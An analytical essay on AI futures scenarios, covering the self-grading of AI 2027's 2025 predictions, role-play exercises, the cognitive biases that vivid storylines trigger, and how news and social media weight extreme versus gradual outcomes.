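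People can check a storyline with dates and numbers as events unfold. This is much harder with a set of scenarios whose authors expect most of them not to happen. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which scores 15 quantitative predictions by pace. A score of 1 means that the world moved as fast as the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall result was about 65 per cent of the story's pace.

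| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The figure of 65 per cent depends on how the graders, who were scoring their own story, combined the scores. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which the graders thought less informative than what AI could do with it, so they averaged within categories first and got between 58 and 66 per cent. This choice was reasonable, and it lowered their score. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84.

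Two of the scores are hard to interpret. By METR's measurements, coding ability advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the team's published curve, which contained an error. The score for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up the people who develop it, was 17 per cent. One of the graders explained in an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had changed its mind about how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The team had published the story before METR released a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The low score therefore reflects a bad starting estimate more than slow progress afterwards.

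The authors also judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, though some were easy to meet. For example, they predicted that companies would update their models frequently but didn't say how often. Other predictions are hard to grade. The story's ending depends on its claims about whether AI systems share their developers' goals, but one reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that no one can grade these claims until something goes badly wrong.

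In the story, the takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, those 21 months become about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), which moves the start to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end to mid-2029. The graders expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they pushed the dates back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) evaluated the predictions again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and raised their estimate, concluding that the world was moving about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the story.

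By November, one measure had moved ahead of *AI 2027*. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and estimated that its progress was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by then. But outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The estimate also covers only one company and one item on the list, so it cannot replace the score for the whole list.

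The story's writers assigned all these grades themselves. They deserve credit for publishing a poor score, but outsiders using other evidence reach different conclusions. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the story with data on how OpenAI staff use AI. He finds that the length of real research tasks the systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the story implied. Ordinary research is messier than the tidy, computer-marked tasks that tests favour. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

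The grades are also hard to use for choosing between a gradual future and a rapid one, because the predictions for 2025 come from the part of the story that mostly extended existing trends. Someone who expected AI to spread slowly through the economy could have made many of the same predictions, including that agents would struggle to attract users. A score of 65 or 90 per cent measures how well the authors extended those trends. It gives much less support to the later chapters, in which AI speeds up AI research, and the graders themselves doubted that anyone could be confident by the end of 2026 whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

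The comparison was still useful because it exposed an assumption. The story gives OpenBrain a lead of several months over its American rivals, which makes the committee's vote in October 2027 decisive. If the rivals are only weeks behind, a company that stops using its best system may leave the decision to the next company. A scenario set that just rated competition as high would have been correct, but it would not have shown that the outcome depends on the size of the lead.

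### Desirable paths and role-play

Other storylines start from a future that their authors would like to see. *AI Pathways*, published in 2025 by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, describes two routes to 2035. In the Tool AI path, developers avoid highly autonomous general systems and build powerful AI as tools that people control. The "d/acc" path favours defensive technologies and spreads power among many groups. The Tool AI path comes closer to a mundane outcome than either ending of *AI 2027*, because people and institutions keep making the important decisions.

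When a storyline describes a desirable path, critics should ask whether each choice is feasible and who would have a reason to make it. The storyline isn't a prediction, so a missed date in 2028 would not refute it. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, released a storyline of this kind in July 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and called it "the least bad plan we currently know of". It has also urged people who propose AI policies to stress-test them in concrete scenarios, since working out details such as who enforces a policy in its third year may reveal flaws in a proposal that looked sound.

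In role-play, the players' choices produce the story. Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Cambridge helped to develop, puts players in charge of governments and AI companies. They choose policies and research investments over several rounds, and facilitators work out the consequences. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (2020) describes more than 30 events that used early versions of the game, with between 3 and 70 participants. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It reports that races between teams often destabilised the simulated world, that players struggled to maintain the international agreements they reached, and that weak cybersecurity or an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

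RAND's Day After AGI exercises are narrower. Participants play senior US national security officials responding to a crisis involving advanced AI. In one exercise, called Robot Insurgency, AI agents carry out damaging cyberattacks, and the players don't know at first who or what is behind them. The best response depends on who or what is responsible, because retaliating against a foreign government makes little sense if no government controls the agents. Exercises like this can reveal that officials lack a plan, or a way to find out what they most need to know.

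Role-play corrects one weakness of a written story, which is that the author decides how everyone behaves. A player in the role of a Chinese official may refuse a deal that an American author had assumed. How often an ending occurs across many games would mostly reflect the rules, the facilitators and the people who chose to play, rather than how likely that ending is. If the designers build a game around a race to transformative AI, or open it on the day after a crisis, players have little chance to reach a gradual future, even if such a future is likely.

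### The shortage of ordinary storylines

Few storylines about gradual integration are as detailed as *AI 2027*, which invited alternative scenarios and planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones. One direct reply, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, forecasts that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of 2027 and that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. These predictions can be checked, but they are a list and don't explain what firms, courts and voters do in the meantime. "A bright winter", the Centre for Future Generations' account of a plateau in AI progress, does have a plot that runs to 2029, but it is one of ten endings and much shorter than *AI 2027*.

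A gradual future is probably harder to write as a single storyline than the one in *AI 2027*, which can follow one company, a few rivals and a committee facing a vote. A gradual future involves thousands of smaller decisions, such as whether a hospital changes its rota or an insurer covers mistakes made by software, and no single decision settles the outcome. Its trends are also harder to extend. There are published curves for test scores and computing power, but the pace at which accountants or planning offices reorganise their work varies by place and is often not measured.

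The people best placed to write a detailed story of gradual change may distrust the exercise. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's social effects are hard to predict, so assigning dates to those effects would conflict with their view. Their caution is defensible, but it leaves the gradual path with mostly arguments, while the rapid path has a vivid account that readers can examine line by line. Gradual change therefore gets too little attention, though this does not show that people underestimate its probability.

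A storyline of gradual change could be equally detailed. It could follow a hospital trust, a mid-sized insurer and a tax office from 2026 to 2036, and specify the date of the first major liability ruling, the share of staff who work with AI every day and the year productivity rises. Its author would have to explain why a firm keeps paying people for work that AI can do better and more cheaply, and for how many years. Those who expect rapid change doubt there is a good explanation, but with dates in the storyline, both sides could see when it had failed.

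## How vivid stories change judgments of probability

A detailed storyline such as *AI 2027* gives readers claims to check, but its detail can also make a future seem more likely than it is. Psychologists have studied this effect for decades, along with others that could raise or lower the probability people assign to a mundane outcome. In their best-known experiments, they asked people about elections, tennis, medical symptoms and Soviet diplomacy, not AI scenarios, so any conclusions about AI are inferences.

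### Why an added cause makes an event seem likelier

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen, because whenever both happen, each of them happens. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed how readily people break this rule. They described Linda to 142 students as an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the feminist bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judged how well each statement matched the description instead of how many possibilities it covered.

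Their experiment on forecasts is closer to the debate about AI. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric means were 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the suspension and invasion together, so the average estimate for the narrower event was more than three times as high.

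The invasion gave a reason for the break. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people consider how likely the effect would be if the cause had already happened, and that this high probability raises their estimate of both happening. Adding a motive can have the same effect. When students read about a businessman under police investigation, 23 per cent thought it more likely that he had killed one of his employees than that he was a drug addict. The figure was 50 per cent among students whose version of the statement added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police.

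A reader of AI scenarios could easily make the same mistake. Many people would reject the claim that AI systems will seize control of critical infrastructure by 2035. If the story adds that a foreign rival steals a model and that the developer skips its safety tests to stay ahead, the takeover has a cause and the developer has a motive. The longer version is less probable but may well seem more believable. Montgomery and Nelson argue that the more detailed and vivid AI scenarios are, the likelier they will seem.

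Expertise gives limited protection against this error. In problems that Tversky and Kahneman gave to 103 physicians, an average of 91 per cent ranked a combination of a typical and an unusual symptom as likelier than the unusual symptom alone. Training in statistics helped when people could compare the two statements about Linda directly, though 36 per cent of graduate students with such training still ranked them the wrong way round. The training made little difference when people saw only one of the statements. Most readers of an AI storyline are in that position, because they don't see the ending stated on its own for comparison.

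One objection to the conjunction effect, associated with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, is that people misread the word "and", taking "bank tellers and feminists" to include everyone in either group. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues tested this with 1,032 people online in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). Participants estimated that, on average, 9.9 of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, while other participants estimated that 18.8 were "bank tellers and feminists". The less ambiguous "bank tellers and are feminists" produced almost the same answer as the original wording, so the effect is real, but an extra detail doesn't always produce it. For a second character, James, participants estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him were Republicans and 15.2 were Republicans and artists.

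Another objection is that people take more care when something depends on the answer. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that mild incentives significantly reduced the share of people making the error, and that the share fell sharply again when people could consult one another, especially in groups of three. But incentives don't always work. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of die rolls they had chosen came up, and 65 per cent chose a sequence that was certain to be less likely than another on offer, compared with 62 per cent when the money was hypothetical.

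Changing the form of the question can make this error much less common. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the students, 65 per cent gave the higher figure to the narrower group. That fell to 25 per cent when the questions asked for the number of men out of 100, and to 11 per cent when students also estimated how many were over 55. This seems to conflict with the results for Linda, where counting people out of 100 did not remove the effect. The results probably differ because Tversky and Kahneman's students answered both questions, while Chandrashekar and colleagues showed each participant only one. A planner could use the same method for AI by asking, "Out of 100 ways the next decade could go, in how many does a takeover happen? In how many does it happen after a model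 is stolen?"

### How likely is a ten-step story?

Suppose a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. A reader who finds every step plausible may be surprised that the whole story is so unlikely.

The steps in an AI storyline are rarely independent, though. In a ten-step story, for example, there might be a 50 per cent chance that AI can automate AI research. If it can, each step has a 98 per cent chance, and if it can't, each has a 62 per cent chance. Any single step still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all ten is (0.98^10 + 0.62^10) / 2, or about 41 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent if the steps were independent. If one unknown fact settled every step, they would all succeed or fail together, and the story would have an 80 per cent chance.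 Some steps also make others less likely, as when the theft of one model leads a company to protect the next, and this can push the story's chance below 11 per cent.

The author's 80 per cent figures may already take the links between steps into account. If each figure is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened, the combined probability is again 11 per cent. Such conditional figures are hard to judge. To estimate the eighth step, a critic has to imagine a world in which seven surprising things have already happened and revise many other beliefs to fit. A critic who fails to do this will set the later figures, and so the combined probability, too low.

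An outcome can be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. If five routes to a takeover each had an 11 per cent chance and no two could happen together, a takeover would have a 55 per cent chance. A story of gradual change that follows a hospital, an insurer and a tax office through ten dated events is just as unlikely as a ten-step takeover story if the steps have the same probabilities. Critics who multiply the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* and then compare the result with "AI spreads gradually" are comparing one precise path with a very large range of futures. The comparison would be fairer if they also estimated the chance of the broad outcome that the story illustrates.

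Tversky and Kahneman describe a related error, in which people tend to favour an outcome that needs a sequence of likely steps over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. If ten independent steps each have an 80 per cent chance of success, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one fails, even though each is unlikely to fail. If a gradual future follows whenever any step on the rapid path fails, people may underestimate its probability for this reason. The argument applies equally to catastrophe, which could come through misuse, war or loss of control. Someone who dismisses each route separately as far-fetched may underestimate their combined probability.

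Detail may still be useful. Tversky and Kahneman note that a forecast of inflation between 6 and 9 per cent can be more useful than one between 3 and 12 per cent, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Lifland defended the detail in *AI 2027* on similar grounds. But a story's usefulness should not be treated as evidence that it is probable.

### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an event can make people think it more likely, even if they read no argument for it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment conducted before the 1976 US presidential election, in which 97 students were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference.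 Carroll concluded that ease of imagining was enough to account for the effect. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

In a second experiment, Carroll asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its season record did not differ. Imagining an outcome may therefore affect predictions of a memorable event more than it affects numerical estimates. If the same is true of AI, a story about mass unemployment might make readers expect a jobs crisis without changing their forecast of the unemployment rate.

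In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended the result to personal events. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to think it was more likely to happen to them. Homeowners who had pictured themselves enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe later. AI scenarios might therefore influence how people prepare as well as what they believe, which is one reason governments commission them.

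Fear may strengthen the effect. Montgomery and Nelson argue that frightening AI scenarios lead people to confuse what could happen with what is likely, and that doomsday stories have an advantage over hopeful ones because people are more sensitive to losses than to gains. They base this on general psychology and report no test with AI scenarios. Greater concern about losses distorts a judgment of probability only if fear also raises the estimate, for example from 2 per cent to 20 per cent.

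### Dividing one outcome into several

A set of scenarios can affect probabilities through the way it divides up the future. Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994), according to which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence a person has in mind for it. The judged probability of A over B is then

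P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

In an invented example, a person's support is 6 for a mundane outcome, 2 for utopia and 2 for dystopia, so the mundane outcome gets 6/10, or 60 per cent. The person then considers four separate stories instead of "dystopia": an engineered pandemic, a permanent dictatorship, a war between machines and a takeover by AI. Each story brings to mind some evidence that the single word did not, and each has a support of 1.5. Dystopia as a whole now has 6, the total is 14, and the mundane outcome falls to 6/14, or 43 per cent, even though the person has learned nothing new about the world.

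The same method can raise the judged probability of the mundane outcome. If an author replaced that outcome with stories about a hospital, a school and an insurer, each with a support of 3, its total support would be 9. With utopia and dystopia still at 2 each, its judged probability would be 9/13, or 69 per cent. Support theory therefore predicts that people will give more probability to whichever part of the future has been spelled out, not that they will always underestimate ordinary futures.

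When people judge several possibilities separately, their probabilities can add up to more than 100 per cent. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 Stanford students and staff that a college student was taking a certain course and was majoring in one of four social sciences. Participants judged the probability of each major in turn. The four answers for a course should add up to 100 per cent, but only seven participants had totals of 100 per cent or less. Earlier researchers had also found totals above 100 per cent among physicians and options traders.

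Koehler and colleagues attribute this to people discounting the alternatives that a question doesn't name. In the invented example, suppose that alternatives get only half their support when they aren't listed. A person asked whether the future will be mundane then compares 6 with 2 (half of 4) and answers 75 per cent. Asked separately about dystopia, the same person compares 2 with 4 (half of 8) and answers 33 per cent, and gives the same answer for utopia. The three probabilities add up to 142 per cent. A survey that asks only about catastrophe, or only about whether AI will be absorbed gradually, may therefore overstate the probability of the outcome it names.

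The totals in the experiment were also higher for courses that fitted all four majors well, such as statistics, than for courses that fitted them poorly, such as French literature. Evidence that favours every option about equally should not change their probabilities, but it raised them all. News of an impressive AI system could similarly make a medical revolution, an AI takeover and steady productivity growth each seem more likely to someone who considers them one at a time.

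People underestimate possibilities that aren't named, and this matters most when the mundane outcome is left as "something else". In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave car mechanics a list of reasons why a car might not start, with some important ones missing. The mechanics should have added the probability of the missing reasons to "other problems", but they added only about half of it. If an AI questionnaire described six dramatic futures and ended with "none of these", respondents would probably underestimate the chance of gradual change in the same way.

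Later work has shown that dividing an outcome into parts can also make it seem less likely. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) questioned 162 students in Britain and the United States. One problem described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that she hated some types of pet. Some students saw "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others saw "horses or some other types of pets". Across the problems, students gave an average probability of 44.6 per cent when the description included an untypical example such as horses, and 56.2 per cent when it included no example. Descriptions with typical examples such as tarantulas averaged 57.3 per cent, not reliably different from those with no example.

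This contradicts support theory, which predicts that spelling out an outcome never lowers its judged probability. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people sometimes average the support for the examples instead of adding it, so a weak example lowers the overall judgment. The untypical examples had this effect only when they were part of the question, and students who had merely memorised a list containing them were unaffected.

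This result suggests that dividing dystopia into four stories may raise the probability readers assign to it, if they find all four credible. But readers may take the whole category less seriously if one story is about a machine that destroys humanity to make paperclips, a scenario Montgomery and Nelson call extraordinarily implausible. AI safety advocates could therefore weaken their case by listing every conceivable disaster.

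### How the length of a list affects the answer

People who are unsure how to divide probability among a list of options often lean towards equal shares. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described this tendency in 2005 and traced it to the share people would give each option if they knew nothing about any of them. The probability they give an option therefore depends partly on how many options are listed.

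A simple model of judged probability gives half the weight to a person's real belief and half to an equal split among the options. Suppose the person believes the mundane outcome has a 70 per cent chance. The model gives that outcome 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 33.3, or about 52 per cent, when it is one of three options, and 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10, or 40 per cent, when it is one of ten. The half weight is an assumption, and people who know a subject well would presumably rely more on their beliefs.

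The proportion of mundane scenarios varies widely between scenario sets. The Centre for Future Generations has ten endings, only one of which is clearly mundane, and the person in the example would give that ending a probability of 40 per cent. The British government's 2026 set has two mundane scenarios out of five, and the same person would give those two a combined probability of 55 per cent.

A short list of scenarios exaggerates the probability of any single unlikely future more than a long list does. Under the model, a person who believes that one particular catastrophe has a 3 per cent chance would put it at 18 per cent on a list of three and 6.5 per cent on a list of ten. A long list lowers the estimate for the mundane outcome only when most of the added options describe something else. If seven of the ten options were gradual futures, the person's estimate of 70 per cent for the mundane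 outcome would not change. Readers can protect themselves against these distortions by writing down probabilities for a few broad outcomes before they look at the scenarios, then dividing each figure among the stories that belong to it.

### What happens when experts work with scenarios

Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked them to consider detailed ways the future of countries such as Canada could unfold, including a break-up. As they did so, they raised their probability estimates for many of the scenarios, and the total could exceed 100 per cent. The effect was stronger among "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better, than among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. Foxes can see how many different stories might come true, which is normally a strength, but here it led them to give too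 much probability to too many stories. Canada stayed together, so raising the estimate for its break-up made the forecast less accurate.

People who estimate an uncertain quantity, such as the price of oil in five years, tend to give too narrow a range. In experiments published in 1993, Schoemaker found that scenarios could lead people to widen such ranges. He suggested that a vivid story makes an extreme value seem more believable than it should, which offsets the overconfidence that had excluded it.

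Tetlock's and Schoemaker's results are compatible because whether a scenario exercise makes a person's estimate more accurate depends on their initial estimate. Suppose the evidence supports a 70 per cent chance of a mundane outcome and a scenario workshop lowers everyone's estimate by 15 points. An official who began at 90 per cent ends at 75, much closer to the evidence, while a researcher who began at 65 ends at 50, further from it. Shell's managers in 1972 were like the official, since they expected business as usual and needed a strong account of how it could fail. People who work full time on AI takeover scenarios may gain more from a detailed account of slow adoption.

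### Biases that favour the ordinary future

Several other biases encourage people to expect too little change. In 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave the name "status quo bias" to people's tendency to keep an existing arrangement more often than they would choose it if starting fresh. Their finding is about choices, so it doesn't prove that people think change is unlikely. It is more relevant to preparation, because a ministry may keep its current plan even after its officials accept that the plan suits only one future.

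Disaster researchers call the tendency to interpret warnings of danger as signs of ordinary trouble "normalcy bias". For example, people smell smoke and assume that someone has burned the toast. The comparison with AI is loose, since people have minutes to react to a fire but may have years to react to AI, with many false alarms on the way. It fits best where a warning resembles a familiar problem. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, for instance, managers may see it as one more hacking incident.

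People may also treat a small probability as zero. According to Montgomery and Nelson, the FBI and the US aviation regulator did not act on warnings about aircraft as weapons before the attacks of September 2001 because they thought the plot highly unlikely. Rounding a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe down to zero adds at most three percentage points to the probability of other outcomes. It affects preparation far more, because few organisations spend money on something they regard as impossible.

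Availability can also make the ordinary future seem more likely, because the present is easy to bring to mind. Montgomery and Nelson warn that planners may concentrate on existing AI systems and overlook new and more disruptive uses. They also recommend that planners rewrite the future as little as possible in their scenarios. In 2020 they said that assuming humanity will soon reach the "singularity", a point of runaway technological change, would break this rule. The rule helps to keep scenarios realistic, but it also assumes some of the continuity that people who expect rapid progress dispute.

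Poor intuition about exponential growth has a similar effect. In a 1975 study, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria found that people who tried to extend exponentially growing series guessed far too low. Something that doubles every six months grows from 1 to 4 in a year and to 1,024 in five years. A person who assumed it would keep growing by 3 each year would expect it to reach only 16.

This is probably the strongest psychological reason to think people underestimate how fast AI systems will improve. It is a weaker reason to think they underestimate how fast society will change, since institutions may change much more slowly than the software.

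### Who is likely to make which mistake

A manager who has never thought seriously about AI will probably expect too much continuity, because the manager's plans assume a future like the present and nobody has described a disruption in enough detail to make it imaginable. Someone who has just read a vivid takeover story, and must then choose among ten futures, nine of them dramatic, is more likely to give gradual change too little probability. Other things being equal, this risk is greater for someone who reads alone, sees no rival account and never has to estimate the probability of a takeover apart from the story's details.

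Many people are influenced by vivid stories but also expect life to continue much as it is. A software engineer may read AI takeover stories every week and still save for retirement as though nothing will change. The stories might raise the engineer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe without affecting those savings plans. The same person could then give catastrophe too much weight when estimating its probability and too little when preparing for it.

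The experiments on these biases used different questions and measured different things, so their results can't be combined to show whether people underestimate the mundane outcome overall. Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment in which one group reads *AI 2027*, another reads an equally detailed and well-written story of gradual change, and a third reads an article on an unrelated subject. All three groups would then estimate the chances of the same few broad outcomes, immediately after reading and again a month later. If the gradual story raised estimates of gradual change as much as *AI 2027* raised estimates of a takeover, the shortage of ordinary storylines would be affecting how likely people think each outcome is, as well as which outcomes they think about.

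## Why public discussion favours extreme outcomes

Vivid stories can distort people's estimates only if people come across them. Researchers who have counted the topics of articles and videos about AI mostly find that everyday subjects such as jobs, scams and funny videos get far more attention than extinction or miracle cures. Critics of the AI debate often assume instead that people see extreme stories constantly, because news and social media alternate between predictions of salvation and doom. Extreme outcomes are more prominent in viral posts and in arguments among AI developers, campaigners and policymakers.

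### What the news covers

The most useful figures on catastrophe come from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They collected 31,252 freely available articles related to AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. With the help of a language model, they found 12,385 that reported some harm from AI and sorted the harms into seven categories. An article could count towards more than one. The five most common categories in the United States were:

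| Type of harm | Share of US articles that reported a harm |
|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental damage | 37.3% |
| Misuse, such as cyberattacks and targeted manipulation | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| Unsafe or failing AI systems | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |

The category for unsafe or failing systems includes both fears of extinction and complaints about chatbots with weak guardrails, so extinction's own share must be below 20 per cent. In this category, right-leaning American outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote more about unreliable products. Only about 40 per cent of all articles in the collection reported any harm. If the American proportion was similar, the entire category featured in about 8 per cent of American articles on AI.

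Other studies find more positive coverage of AI than negative. A review of 30 studies, cited in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found that coverage mostly judged AI positively and treated it as an economic story. In the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), researchers coded 47 per cent of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies as positive and 32 per cent as neutral. Business coverage is likely to be positive about AI, so the Danish result may not apply to news in general.

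However, articles about everyday AI are not necessarily about a mundane future. A report on pupils who use chatbots for homework describes ordinary life with AI today without covering how schools might change over twenty years. These studies counted topics and tone, not the kinds of future described, so gradual change could still get little attention even though everyday AI gets plenty.

The news samples are also old, apart from the Danish one. In September 2026, after a warning by former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon spread widely online, Fortune (2026) reported that the claim that AI could cause human extinction had moved from AI researchers and effective-altruist forums into mainstream American politics. Senators as different as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz were now discussing it. Extinction would probably make up a larger share of news from late 2026 than Allaham and colleagues found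 in their sample.

### What people watch and share

The best evidence from 2026 is *Memes > Doom*, an analysis on the blog Free Systems of about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos posted that year, with more than two billion views in total. Language models sorted the video transcripts by whether they embraced or opposed AI, then gave each video a topic. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that opposed it by about three to one.

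The published shares for each topic, weighted by views, apply only within one of these two groups. The last column below shows them as rough shares of the whole, assuming the three-to-one ratio also holds for views.

| Topic | Group | Share of group | Approximate share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and visual effects | Adopters | 43% | 32% |
| Careers and productivity | Adopters | 25% | 19% |
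| Creative tools | Adopters | 15% | 11% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | Adopters | 1% | Under 1% |
| Theft of creative work | Resisters | 22% | 6% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | Resisters | 19% | 5% |
| Job losses | Resisters | 13% | 3% |
| Existential risk | Resisters | 8% | 2% |
| Energy and data centres | Resisters | 6% | 2% |

Very little of this attention goes to either great benefit or catastrophe. Even the resisters watch far more about stolen art than about extinction, and their videos about jobs are often personal, such as one in which a games creator complains that AI is replacing him.

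One reader of *Memes > Doom* objected that views are not endorsement, since people may watch a video because they hate it. Another questioned whether a meme made with AI expresses any opinion about AI. Both objections weaken the claim that adopters outnumber resisters, but they matter less when the figures are used to measure attention, because someone who hates a video has still watched it. A more serious problem is that the researchers searched for videos using keywords linked to positive or negative feelings about AI, so the choice of keywords affects the three-to-one ratio, and the search would have missed many neutral videos.

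Extreme claims can still reach huge audiences through a few posts. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer predicted on X that AI would soon devastate professional jobs. His post drew more than 80 million views in about a week, according to *The AI panic ignores something important* (Olson, 2026). The videos in *Memes > Doom* averaged about 80,000 views each, so Shumer's post got roughly as many views as a thousand of them. Platforms count views differently, so the comparison is loose, but it shows why a study that counts each article once can miss what people remember.

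Extreme outcomes also feature heavily in arguments among specialists. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines 57 interviews with AI professionals with an analysis of 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets. It identifies three main debates: how developers should build AI, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. None of the three is about how quickly hospitals or courts can adapt, which is central to the gradual path.

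Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the superintelligence worldview dominates the discourse is therefore more plausible for specialists than for the public. Even among specialists, it has become harder to say that people ignore the alternative view, that AI is a normal technology. The journalist Derek Thompson argues that the most urgent disputes about AI policy come down to whether that view is right. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he calls Narayanan and Kapoor's essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI he has seen.

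### Why dramatic futures spread

Journalists look for what is new and what is threatening in any subject, and AI offers both. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, had language models judge the tone and the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations. They also examined 4,000 articles that their search had caught but that were mainly about something else. In North America, 33.1 per cent of the AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8 per cent of the others. In China, India and the Middle East, between 12.8 and 14.7 per cent of the AI articles were negative.

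North American journalists therefore write more grimly than others about AI, but they write even more grimly about other subjects. Their AI articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but this gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman accounted for the articles' tone. Some of that drop is expected, because a language model that detects a warning in an article is likely to label the article negative too. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence that a general taste for bad news explains much of the pattern.

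Slow change rarely gives journalists an event to report. If the share of firms using AI rises by half a percentage point a month, it could go from 10 per cent to 40 in five years, but no particular day would give an editor a reason to put it on the front page. A resignation, a lawsuit or a model release happens on a particular date and involves people a reporter can interview.

Writers also reuse plots from earlier stories. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will give them much longer lives, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope it will free them from work, but fear becoming obsolete. They hope it will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then stop needing one another. They hope it will give them power over their enemies, but fear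 that it will rise up against them. Each hope tends to become its matching fear when people lose control of the technology.

Writers can easily turn a hope about AI into its opposite, which helps to explain why utopian and dystopian stories are so alike. There is no similar tradition of stories about mundane futures, such as one in which an insurer takes twelve years to change how it handles claims. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that popular stories had polarised the debate and drawn attention away from what the technology could do. One said that the wonderful stories in books on superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that this ease doesn't show where the greatest risk lies.

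Some people have a financial reason to exaggerate what AI will do. A company that needs billions of dollars for computing power, for example, has to persuade investors that its product will change the world. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found signs of this in 208 articles that three leading American newspapers published in the year before ChatGPT's release. The coverage was generally cautious and focused on current uses, but it was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors.

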